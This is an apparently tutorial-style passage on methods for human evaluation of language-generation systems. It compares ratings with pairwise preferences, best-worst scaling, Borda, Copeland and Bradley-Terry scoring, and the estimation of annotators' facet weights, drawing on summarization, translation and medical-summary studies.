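Many forms let annotators choose between "slightly better" and "much better". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar pattern between people. The more strongly several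 annotators preferred the same answer, the more likely another annotator was to prefer it too.

Neither result shows that the steps between degrees of preference are equal, so the objection to averaging Likert scores applies here too. The evaluator can avoid this problem by ranking systems only on which output annotators preferred and using the degrees to identify doubtful votes. In *Command A*, including the degrees in the win rate didn't change the ranking of models, though offering them helped annotators feel confident in their answers.

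A vote doesn't explain why someone preferred one text, so reasons are worth recording too. Wang and colleagues collected a written justification with each preference, and Li and colleagues removed workers who never gave one. Free text can reveal faults that the evaluator hadn't thought of, but someone has to read and classify it. A short checklist, with entries such as "false statement" and "missing main point", is quicker to analyse. With either method, the reason people give may not be the one that led to their choice.

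### Best-worst scaling

In *best-worst scaling*, annotators see a small set of outputs, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. If they pick *a* as best and *d* as worst, their choices imply that *a* beats *b*, *c* and *d*, and that *b* and *c* both beat *d*. Two choices therefore settle five of the six possible pairs, all except *b* against *c*.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used the method to score 3,207 English words and phrases by how positive they were. They generated twice as many sets as there were terms, so that each term appeared in eight different sets and never twice in the same one. A term's score was the share of times annotators chose it as most positive minus the share of times they chose it as most negative, which gives a number between −1 and 1. (They found the scores more reliable than ratings, but words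 are much quicker to compare than summaries.)

To apply this to its ten summarizers, the organisation could make five sets of four summaries for each of its 300 articles, with every system appearing in two of the sets. If annotators picked a system as best in 240 of its 600 sets and as worst in 60, it would score 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The 3,000 choices across all 1,500 sets would yield 7,500 pairwise results, whereas 3,000 ordinary comparisons would yield 3,000. Annotators would read 6,000 summaries with either method, but they would read an article 1,500 times with sets of four and 3,000 times with pairs.

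However, annotators must keep four summaries in mind at once, which is hard if the summaries are long. The five results from a set also aren't independent, because one mistaken choice of the best summary can make up to three of them wrong. A significance test that treats the five results as independent will overstate the certainty of the ranking.

### Win rates, Borda and Copeland

Suppose annotators compare each pair of three systems, A, B and C, 20 times, with no ties. A beats B 14 to 6, B beats C 13 to 7, and A beats C 15 to 5.

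The simplest summary is the *win rate*, the share of a system's comparisons that it wins. A wins 29 of its 40 comparisons (72.5%), B wins 19 (47.5%) and C wins 12 (30%). Win rates are comparable only if the systems faced similar opponents. If annotators had compared B with C 100 times instead of 20, and B had still won 65% of those comparisons, B's win rate would have been 71 out of 120, or 59%, without B being any better.

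The *Borda count* avoids this problem. In an election, it gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. With pairwise data, a system's Borda score is the average of its win rates against each of the other systems, and each opponent counts equally however many times annotators compared the pair. B's score is (30% + 65%) / 2, or 47.5%, in both versions of the example.

In *Active Evaluation*, Mohankumar and Khapra (2022) count one system as beating another if annotators prefer its output more than half the time. A system's *Copeland score* is the share of the other systems it beats, regardless of the margin. A scores 1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.

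The Copeland score ignores margins, so it can depend on a very close result. Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots and human speakers on how engaging they were, and published win rates for every pairing. The chatbot Lost in Conversation beat five of its seven opponents and the chatbot Interesting beat four, so Lost in Conversation has the higher Copeland score. But its Borda score is lower, at 52% compared with 54% for Interesting. Its higher Copeland score depends on its narrow win over Interesting, by 52% to 48%. Against human speakers it did much worse than Interesting, with a win rate of 35% compared with 48%. When margins are this narrow, Borda scores are the safer summary.

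### The Bradley-Terry model

The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each system a strength, s, and assumes that the log-odds of one system beating another equal the difference between their strengths:

log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = s(A) − s(B)

If s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of A and B, then P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))). A has a 50% chance of winning when the strengths are equal, and about a 73% chance when its strength is higher by 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the strengths, so the evaluator can set any one strength to zero.

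The usual method is to choose the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. With these strengths, each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In the example, if B's strength is set to 0, A's is about 0.73 and C's is about −0.51.

| Pair | Difference in strength | Predicted win rate | Predicted wins | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.73 | 67% | 13.5 | 14 |
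| B over C | 0.51 | 62% | 12.5 | 13 |
| A over C | 1.24 | 78% | 15.5 | 15 |

A's predicted wins add up to 13.5 + 15.5 = 29, its actual total. B's are 6.5 + 12.5 = 19, and C's are 7.5 + 4.5 = 12.

The individual pairs don't match exactly because no single scale fits all three results. The observed log-odds are 0.85 for A over B and 0.62 for B over C. On a single scale these would add up to 1.47 for A over C, but the observed value is 1.10. With only 20 comparisons per pair, chance could easily cause a mismatch of this size.

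If annotators compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry strengths rank the systems in the same order as win rates do. The model is most useful when the comparisons are uneven or some are missing, for example when the evaluator chooses pairs based on earlier results. If nobody had compared A with C, the model would have used the other two results to predict an 81% win rate for A. A system that wins every comparison gets an infinite strength. Adding half a win to each side of every pair prevents this.

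### Condorcet winners and cycles

A *Condorcet winner* is a system that beats every other system head to head. A is the Condorcet winner in the example, and all four methods rank it first. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a case where the methods disagree. With one choice of numbers, A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner and has the highest Copeland score, but B's Borda score is 64% against A's 60%. The Bradley-Terry model also ranks B first if annotators compare all pairs equally often.

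B ranks above A only because it beats C so heavily. Without C, A would lead on every measure, so including a weak system can change the order of the two best. Comparing every system with one fixed competitor, as in *Command A*, can also give a misleading order. If C is that competitor, B looks far better than A, although annotators who see A and B together prefer A.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) describes the classic case, in which three equally large groups of annotators hold these rankings:

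- Group 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Group 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Group 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

If two-thirds of annotators prefer system A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the majority preferences form a cycle, even if every annotator is consistent. All three systems have the same Borda and Copeland scores. The Bradley-Terry model gives them equal strengths, so it predicts that annotators will split 50-50 on each pair, when 67% actually prefer one system. More votes won't improve the prediction, because the model gives each system a single number, and no three numbers can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

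Xing proves that a single strength scale fits the win rates exactly only if the log-odds around every cycle add up to zero. In the example with three groups, they add up to 3 × 0.69, or about 2.1, so no single scale fits exactly.

Cycles appear in real votes. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined Chatbot Arena votes for four tasks and found cycles in two, image generation and questions about images. In the cycle they give for image generation, each system beats the next in 51% or 52% of votes, so the cycle could be noise. All four tasks had a Condorcet winner, and the one for image generation beat every rival at least 60% of the time. An evaluator who needs only the best system can therefore often find it even when the order of the others is unclear.

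The single scale also seems to be a good approximation for chatbots. Xing analysed 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models and found that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing acknowledges that it may come from mixing different prompts and voters. Publishing each pair's win rate along with the fitted strengths lets readers see where the scale fits badly.

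### What preferences leave out

No particular Bradley-Terry strength means "good enough", because adding 10 to every strength would change none of the model's predictions. An answer can also win a comparison without being good enough. In *PARIKSHA*, annotators picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where both answers contained invented content.

A "both are bad" option fills part of this gap, but annotators' standards can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that period. In the 14 pairs that voters compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Voters had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the votes with a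 winner showed no trend in 2024.

"Both are bad" rates from different periods are therefore not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using votes on other models that had not changed to estimate how much voters' standards had shifted each month. An organisation that repeats its evaluation every year could likewise include a few old pairs of summaries each time to estimate how much its raters' standards have shifted.

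A win rate also doesn't show why a system won, whether for accuracy or merely for length. Xing points out that an even split can mean the two outputs are equally good, or that one is much better in a way annotators didn't notice. For example, if one summary contains an invented figure and annotators don't check the article, the votes may split evenly, and collecting more of them won't expose the error.

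Preferences on named facets and recorded reasons can help explain why one answer won. In *Command A*, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 and could label common faults before choosing between the two. This provides evidence about quality as well as a ranking, but makes each comparison more work.

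## Ratings or preferences: what direct comparisons show

The fairest way to compare ratings with preferences is to collect both for the same outputs. Researchers who have done this mostly measured how much annotators agree on single outputs, whether a repeat of the study would rank the systems the same way, and how long the work takes. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another, or do well on all three even though annotators are judging the wrong thing.

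### Summaries by models from 2017 to 2020

Steen and Markert collected rankings as well as ratings for their 100 news articles. Crowd workers ranked all five summaries of each article from best to worst, without ties, separately for coherence and repetition.

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, used a similar design to compare five-point ratings with best-worst scaling. They took 100 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with summaries by four summarizers. CNN/DailyMail summaries usually have three sentences and few factual errors. XSum summaries have one sentence, and summarizers trained on them make more errors.

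| Facet and dataset | Alpha, ratings | Alpha, ranking or best-worst | Split-half correlation, ratings | Split-half correlation, ranking or best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repetition (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Consistency (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Consistency (XSum) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

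For coherence, ranking produced nearly twice as much agreement on single summaries as rating did. In random subsets of Steen and Markert's data, ranking also needed less annotator time than rating to get close to the full study's result. For repetition, ranking was less reliable and less efficient, although it caught up with more annotator time. Most summaries had no repetition, and annotators complained that this made them hard to rank.

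The two methods still ranked the systems almost identically. The order was the same for repetition, and for coherence it differed only in the placement of the reference summaries and one summarizer, which did not differ significantly under either method. So ranking improved individual judgments much more than it improved the averages.

The results for factual consistency are harder to interpret. On CNN/DailyMail, the four summarizers' average ratings were close together, between 3.86 and 4.02. When 43 workers repeated some of their judgments a week later, their ratings changed by 0.92 points on average, several times the gap between the best and worst system. On XSum, one summarizer averaged 2.79 and the others between 3.29 and 3.43. That summarizer would rank last in both halves of the data, which is enough to produce a high correlation among only four systems. The correlation of 0.93 therefore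 doesn't show that ratings can order the other three.

The studies also seem to conflict. Most summaries had no repetition, and most CNN/DailyMail summaries had few factual errors, yet ratings did better for repetition and best-worst scaling did better for factual consistency. One possible explanation is that the systems differed in repetition, with averages from 4.88 to 6.14 out of 7, so raters had differences to detect. Another is that workers who had to pick the most accurate of four accurate summaries chose the best written or most detailed one instead. If they all did that, their choices would be reliable without measuring factual consistency.

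These summarizers all date from 2017 to 2020. An evaluator comparing current models is more likely to see small differences, as on CNN/DailyMail, than to find one system plainly worse than the others.

### What a comparison cancels and what it discards

Preferences can be more reliable because they remove two sources of variation, the annotator's leniency and the difficulty of the item. With difficulty added, the earlier model of a rating becomes

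rating = quality of the system + difficulty of the item + leniency of the annotator + noise

Suppose difficulty, leniency and noise each have a standard deviation of one point. If two annotators rate system A and system B on different items, the difference between their ratings has a variance of 2 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 6. If they rate the same item, difficulty cancels and the variance is 4. If one annotator rates both outputs for the same item, leniency cancels too and the variance is 2. The number of pairs needed to detect a given gap is proportional to the variance, so the last design needs a third as many pairs as the first.

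A pairwise preference cancels the same two terms, but so does subtracting one person's ratings of both outputs. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, use the term *pseudo-side-by-side* for having one rater score every system's output for a document, seeing one output at a time. They strongly recommend this arrangement after simulating repeated studies from professional translators' annotations. It also cancels tastes that depend on the item, such as a rater's strict views on style in one subject area. Neither this arrangement nor a pairwise preference can cancel a rater's taste for one system's style.

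In Steen and Markert's study, ranking added little to the reliability of the system averages, probably because the annotators already rated all five summaries of each article.

Showing the outputs together may help further, because a fault in one draws attention to the same fault in the other. Tests of language models as judges provide some support for this. In *MENLO* (2025), models graded answers more accurately when they scored two together than when they scored each alone, even when they were given graded examples for the single answers.

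A binary choice also doesn't record how much better the winner was. Suppose system A's summaries are half a point better on six articles out of ten, and system B's are three points better on the other four because A's contain invented facts. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but B is 0.9 points better on average.

Even without such extremes, losing the size of each difference raises the cost of labeling. If the differences between two systems' outputs are normally distributed and the average gap is small, a test that uses only the winner of each pair needs about 57% more pairs than one that uses the size of each difference. Preferences make up for this only if comparing outputs directly cuts the standard deviation of those differences by at least a fifth.

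A forced choice can also make a negligible difference look like a result. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two small GPT models scored the answers in each pair an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. When asked to choose, they still picked winners, but often changed their choice when asked again. People may be more consistent, but a human evaluation that doesn't allow ties has the same problem.

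### Marking errors side by side

Research on machine translation has tested newer systems, with professional translators as annotators. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared three tasks:

- Translators saw one translation at a time and marked the position, type and severity of each error. The researchers calculated a score from these marks.
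- Translators marked errors in the same way, but in two translations side by side.
- Translators saw two translations and said only which was better or much better, or that they were about the same.

The same three translators judged each passage in all three tasks. The team chose ten pairs of systems that an automatic score couldn't clearly separate. The systems came from a 2023 competition, with five pairs translating from Chinese into English and five from English into German.

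Translators marked errors shared by two translations more consistently when they saw the translations side by side than when they saw them one at a time. The rate of consistent marking rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German. An annotator who marks a shared error in only one translation creates a false difference between the two. This fits the tie rates, which were about 7% when translations were marked one at a time and 12–17% when errors were marked side by side.

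Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the other tasks in 2024. Their consistency also improved, though by less, for pairs of systems they never saw together.

Agreement on which translation was better rose less. With side-by-side marking instead of single translations, alpha rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German, but only from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English. Plain preferences reached 0.24 for both language pairs. Their main advantage was cost. Song and colleagues estimate that they cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations.

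Preferences ranked systems nearly as well as error marking did. All three tasks put nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order, and preferences showed no significant difference in the tenth. Preferences separated eight pairs at the 5% level, compared with six for each kind of error marking. By this measure, preferences were at least as sensitive as error marking, although Song and colleagues warn that they can miss subtle differences because annotators call so many ties.

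*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested how many translations to show at once. Professional translators judged English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems, mostly from 2025, and one person. They marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100, so the method combines comparison with rating.

| Translations on screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per passage | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
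| Average gap between two annotators' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Average gap when one annotator scored a translation twice | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Errors marked per passage | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Similarity of rankings from part of the data to the full ranking (tau) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which saved 31% of the time and produced the closest agreement between annotators. But individual annotators were less consistent with their own earlier scores when they saw two or three translations than when they saw one, and the ranking hardly became more stable. Annotators also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, so part of the time saved may reflect less thorough work. However, in a check of 50 Chinese-to-English passages, Song and colleagues found that translators who saw translations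 side by side had marked many accuracy errors that they missed in single translations.

The number of translations on screen also affected the scores. Every system's average was 5.0 to 10.7 points higher with two on screen than with one. The order of the systems barely changed, but with a pass mark of 75, five of the ten would have passed with one translation on screen and nine with two. An evaluator who needs to know whether a system is good enough therefore needs to keep the display the same across evaluations.

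In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), three language models used as judges generally ranked translations more accurately when given two at once, but they were no better at locating the errors.

### When ratings and preferences contradict each other

An annotator who gives two answers the same rating and then prefers one of them has not necessarily made a mistake, since a five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences. Rating A above B and then preferring B is more troubling.

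Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, reported that ratings and preferences disagreed on 59% of 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Crowd workers either rated single answers from 1 to 7 or compared two answers, with "equal" as an option. Each task had a different group of 13 workers, so the result can't show whether individuals contradicted themselves.

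The headline figure also counts ties as disagreements. In 45% of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in only 14%. If a tie against a winner counts as half an agreement, the two methods agreed 63.1% of the time. By the same rule, Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's preferences matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Changing the method therefore caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. The method may still have had some effect, because the 63.1% figure compares the combined answers of two panels, which should be more consistent than one person's.

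Song and colleagues' data come closer to a test of whether raters contradict themselves, because the same translators did every task. Scores from single translations and plain preferences agreed, counting ties, on only 55% of passage pairs. But the two error-marking tasks, which differed only in whether translators saw one translation or two, agreed on just 64%, so most of the inconsistency remained even when translators marked errors both times.

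Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two chatbot answers and then choose between them in the same sitting. The preference, averaged over annotators, correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. When the ratings were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs. These figures probably overstate how well separate judgments would match, since people who have just rated two answers will try to choose consistently, and averaging hides individual errors.

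Ratings and preferences therefore contradict each other mostly on close pairs, where ratings tie or noise decides the winner. But some contradictions arise because seeing two answers together can change what people notice and how much each facet counts. Bansal and colleagues describe a case where people comparing two answers favoured a dense one because the other seemed dull, while people rating single answers marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

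The choice of method can then affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues built two versions of the chatbot, one tuned on a language model's ratings and the other on its preferences. When people compared answers, the version tuned on preferences beat a common opponent 45.1% of the time and the version tuned on ratings 39.2%. When people rated answers, the version tuned on ratings led by 0.7 points. With 553 prompts, the first gap is only about two standard errors and the second could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that the order reverses.

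### Agreement on the wrong thing

Changing the question can matter far more than changing the format. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, introduced RoSE, a collection of 22,000 annotated summaries. On 100 of the articles, they compared four ways of judging summaries. None used pairwise preferences. In three of them, crowd workers rated summaries from 1 to 5:

- on how much they liked the summary, without seeing the article;
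- on how well it covered the article's important content;
- on how similar its content was to that of the reference summary.

The fourth method counts *atomic content units*, which are single facts from the reference summary. The researchers wrote the units, and crowd workers checked whether each one appeared in a system's summary. For example, if the reference summary is "A fire at a Leeds warehouse on Monday injured two workers," its units might be that a fire broke out at a warehouse, that the warehouse is in Leeds, that the fire was on Monday, and that it injured two workers. A summary that leaves out only the day contains three of the four units and scores 0.75.

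Longer summaries have more room for matching facts, so Liu and colleagues also calculate a score with a penalty for length. If a summary is longer than the reference,

adjusted score = share of units found × e^((1 − length of summary / length of reference) / c)

where c controls the strength of the penalty. If c is 2 and the summary is 1.4 times as long as the reference, a score of 0.75 falls to 0.61.

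Crowd workers agreed much better on content units (an alpha of about 0.75) than on any of the ratings (0.22 to 0.35), because each content-unit decision was so small. A 2022 version of GPT-3 came first of four systems when workers rated how much they liked the summaries or how well they covered the article, but last on similarity to the reference and on content units. Content units had the highest agreement, but they measured how closely systems matched the reference summaries, which readers liked least and rated lowest for coverage (2.94, compared with 3.76 for GPT-3).

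The coverage ratings also have problems. Across 12 older summarizers, they correlated at 0.93 with ratings from workers who hadn't seen the article, and at 0.88 with summary length. Longer summaries can cover more, so the correlation with length could partly reflect coverage. But reading the article seems to have made little difference to which systems workers favoured, which is hard to explain if they were judging coverage.

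People don't always prefer longer answers. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. An evaluator has to check in each study whether cues like length influenced the judgments, because raters can agree simply because they share a bias.

The organisation choosing a summarizer could check each method by putting a false figure into the better written of two summaries and seeing how often annotators mark that summary down. If annotators using a method closely agree that the summary with the false figure is better, the method produces consistent but wrong judgments.

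### Collecting both

The best-controlled comparison used paintings rather than text. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts, five for each of three genres, judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities such as composition. The same experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 and compared pairs of paintings on these qualities.

Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W averaged 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for preferences in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality. The experts gave 45,900 preferences and only 3,750 ratings, but the researchers report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgments. Preferences may take longer to collect for text, since comparing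 two paintings is much quicker than reading an article and two summaries.

Preferences gave the experts' order but no fixed scale, so Zhao and colleagues combined the methods. They fitted a strength q to each painting from the preferences, as in the Bradley-Terry model. They then used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors to convert the strengths to the 1–5 scale:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b))

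The anchors determine a and b. If a is 1 and b is 0, a painting with a strength of 0 scores 3.0 and one with a strength of 1 scores 3.9. Two ways of fitting the strengths produced almost the same scores with anchors, but considerably different scores without them.

For text, the simplest hybrid is to have annotators rate both outputs and then choose between them, as in *Command A* and Wang and colleagues' study. The choice adds little work and separates many outputs with equal ratings. Tang and colleagues tried another hybrid, in which annotators picked the best and worst summaries and then scored the gap between them from 1 to 3. On CNN/DailyMail, agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.29 and the split-half correlation from 0.88 to 0.92.

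The organisation could also split its 3,000 judgments between ratings and direct comparisons. One annotator could rate all ten summaries of each of 200 articles, which takes 2,000 judgments. The other 1,000 could go to comparing the four leading systems, with about 167 comparisons for each of the six pairs. The comparisons should use new articles, because a system may have reached the top four partly through luck on the first 200.

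| Purpose | Method | Reason or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Rank systems on a facet where most outputs differ, such as coherence | Ranking or pairwise preferences | Steen and Markert found ranking more reliable and quicker than rating |
| Compare systems on a fault that most outputs lack, such as repetition | Ratings or a yes/no question | Annotators can't meaningfully order faultless outputs |
| Rank systems of nearly equal quality | Pairwise preferences with ties, or best-worst scaling | The evaluator should check that length or style isn't deciding the choice |
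| Rank many systems and keep a score for each facet | Ratings, with one annotator judging every output for an item | This cancels leniency and difficulty, as a preference does |
| Decide whether a system is good enough | Ratings or a yes/no question, with the same number of outputs on screen each time | Average scores rose by 5 to 11 points when Zouhar and colleagues showed two translations instead of one |
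| Find rare but serious faults | A yes/no question about each output | A system can win most comparisons and still have the worst failures |
| Tell developers what to fix | Error marking, preferably side by side | Translators treated shared errors more consistently, but the work costs more than plain preferences |
| Separate outputs that get equal ratings | Hybrid: rate both outputs, then choose | Ratings given first may influence the choice |
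| Rank close systems and place them on a fixed scale | Hybrid: preferences for the order, well-agreed ratings as anchors | Zhao and colleagues tested this on paintings, not text |

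## When annotators weigh qualities differently

Suppose annotators agree that system A's summaries beat system B's by 0.6 points on accuracy and lose to them by 0.8 points on fluency. If an annotator gives accuracy a facet weight of w and fluency the remaining 1 − w, A's overall lead is

0.6w − 0.8(1 − w) = 1.4w − 0.8

Annotators with w above 0.571 prefer A and those with w below it prefer B, even though they agree on every facet rating. A will probably win if the organisation hires editors who care mainly about accuracy, and B will probably win if it hires people who care mainly about easy reading.

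Collecting more votes from the same kind of annotator makes the result more precise, but the result still depends on which kind was chosen. If half the annotators weigh the qualities in a way that favors one system and half in a way that favors the other, they will agree on the better system no more often than chance, which looks like careless work. An evaluator who sees such disagreement has to find out whether annotators' priorities really differ and, if so, decide whose should count.

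### A study of medical summaries

In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) collected both facet ratings and pairwise preferences for six systems that generate conclusions for medical reviews. These reviews combine the evidence from many studies of a treatment. The systems generated each conclusion from the studies' abstracts, and annotators compared it with the target summary, which was the review's own conclusion.

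Two annotators with undergraduate training in biomedicine answered eight questions about 597 summaries, roughly 100 per system. They judged whether each summary was fluent, and whether it covered the same population (such as women with gestational diabetes), intervention (such as metformin) and outcome (such as blood pressure) as the target. They also recorded the direction of the treatment's effect and the strength of the claim, once for the target and once for the system's summary. Both annotators judged 70 of the summaries, which gave these agreement figures:

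| Question | Kappa | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.52 | 87% |
| Population matches | 0.33 | 56% |
| Intervention matches | 0.60 | 77% |
| Outcome matches | 0.24 | 36% |
| Direction of effect in the target | 0.85 | 90% |
| Direction of effect in the system's summary | 0.78 | 90% |
| Strength of claim in the target | 0.30 | 54% |
| Strength of claim in the system's summary | 0.77 | 90% |

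Wang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement on the weaker questions to similar answers, such as "yes" and "partially". But merging those two answers raised agreement on outcomes only from 36% to 44%.

The researchers then reduced the eight answers to four scores. They averaged the matches on population, intervention and outcome into one score, PIO. The other three measured the summary's fluency, whether it gave the same direction of effect as the target, and how closely its strength of claim matched the target's.

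Five raters familiar with biomedical language processing supplied the preferences. Four made 100 comparisons each and one made 50. In each comparison, they saw the target summary and summaries from two systems, and chose the system summary that "more accurately reflects the content of the target summary", or neither. The researchers ranked the systems for each rater, giving one point per win, then combined the five rankings with a Borda count.

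| System | Preferences | Fluency | PIO | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ITTC-2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| BART-large | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| BART (baseline) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| SciSpace | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation between these ranks and the preference ranking is 0.71 for fluency, 0.54 for PIO, and 0.03 for both direction and strength. The raters' preferences therefore seemed to depend on fluency and on whether the summary was about the right patients and treatment, but not on whether it said the treatment worked.

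The raters also differed from one another. One rater's ranking resembled the fluency and PIO rankings, two raters' rankings resembled the PIO and direction rankings, and the other two raters' rankings matched almost none of the facet rankings. Wang and colleagues concluded that annotators weigh facets differently.

### Noise, oversight or different priorities

Six systems are too few to support that conclusion firmly. With that number, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the four correlations does. About 7% of random orderings of six systems would match the fluency ranking as closely as the raters' ordering did.

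Much of the contrast between facets also comes from one system, ITTC-2, which ranked second on preferences, first on fluency and last on direction. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 for fluency, 0.70 for PIO and 0.50 for direction and strength.

The preference ranking was unstable. The researchers resampled each rater's votes with replacement and recalculated the combined ranking 10,000 times. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.716 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.197. The preference ranking therefore resembled resampled versions of itself about as closely as it resembled the fluency ranking. The resampling kept the same five raters each time, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which people took part.

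Each rater's ranking is based on even less data. In 100 comparisons among six systems, each system appears about 33 times, so its win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the true win rates were evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, neighbouring systems would be 6 points apart, and raters with identical priorities would often rank them differently. The raters also judged different pairs of summaries.

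The wording of the question also makes the result harder to interpret. Raters had to say which summary was more accurate, not which one they preferred, so a rater who overlooked a reversed treatment effect was making a mistake rather than expressing a priority. Better instructions might prevent such mistakes, but a difference in priorities would remain.

Different priorities are still a plausible explanation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing rankings can't show how each facet contributes to overall quality. Most of the preferences came with a short written reason, which may be better evidence of what raters cared about.

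### Estimating facet weights

A more direct method is to model individual choices. For annotator i, a logistic regression on two facets has the form

log-odds that i prefers A = a × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) + f × (fluency of A − fluency of B)

where the coefficients a and f come from that annotator's choices. Suppose a is 1.5 and f is 0.9. The facet weight for accuracy is then 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.9), or 0.625. For two summaries that differ by the amounts in the opening example, the log-odds are 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the annotator prefers A about 54% of the time.

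An annotator with coefficients of 15 and 9 has the same facet weights but prefers A about 86% of the time. The ratio between the coefficients reflects the annotator's priorities, and larger coefficients mean the annotator applies those priorities more consistently.

The regression works only if the pairs include trade-offs. If the more accurate summary is always the more fluent one, the data can't show which quality the annotator cared about. The facet ratings should also come from other annotators, because someone who has just chosen A may rate it higher to justify the choice. Noise in the ratings pulls a facet's coefficient towards zero, so a facet that raters judge inconsistently will look less important than it is.

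Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, fitted such regressions to 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two chatbot answers to a medical question and also rated both. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the model does no better than a coin toss and 1 if it predicts every choice with certainty.

| Differences used to predict the choice | Pseudo-R² |
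|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusals and advice to seek further care | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety does. But the first two rows overlap heavily, since they sum to more than 1. Adding the other features to accuracy and harmlessness improves the fit by 0.18, and adding accuracy and harmlessness to the others improves it by 0.14. It is also doubtful that completeness is a surface feature, because a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign can be dangerous.

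The clinicians rarely chose against their own safety ratings. The answer they preferred had the lower rating for harmlessness in 4.0% of comparisons and for accuracy in 2.1%. It was rated no higher than the other answer for harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons and for accuracy in 39.0%, mostly because the two answers tied. Style may decide many choices only because the clinician sees no difference in safety, so clinicians could still be giving safety a very high weight.

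### Separating priorities from noise

Repeated pairs show how much disagreement noise alone would produce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who repeated comparisons preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time overall. Two equally inconsistent people with identical priorities would also agree with each other about 68% of the time, so that level of agreement between annotators doesn't indicate that their priorities differ. If annotators agree with themselves on 80% of repeated pairs but with one another on only 65% of the same pairs, their preferences differ in some stable way.

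Two annotators' preferences may differ consistently because one knows the subject and spots errors that the other misses, even if both give accuracy the same weight. To check, the evaluator can have both annotators rate accuracy separately. If their ratings match but their preferences still differ, different weights become the more likely explanation.

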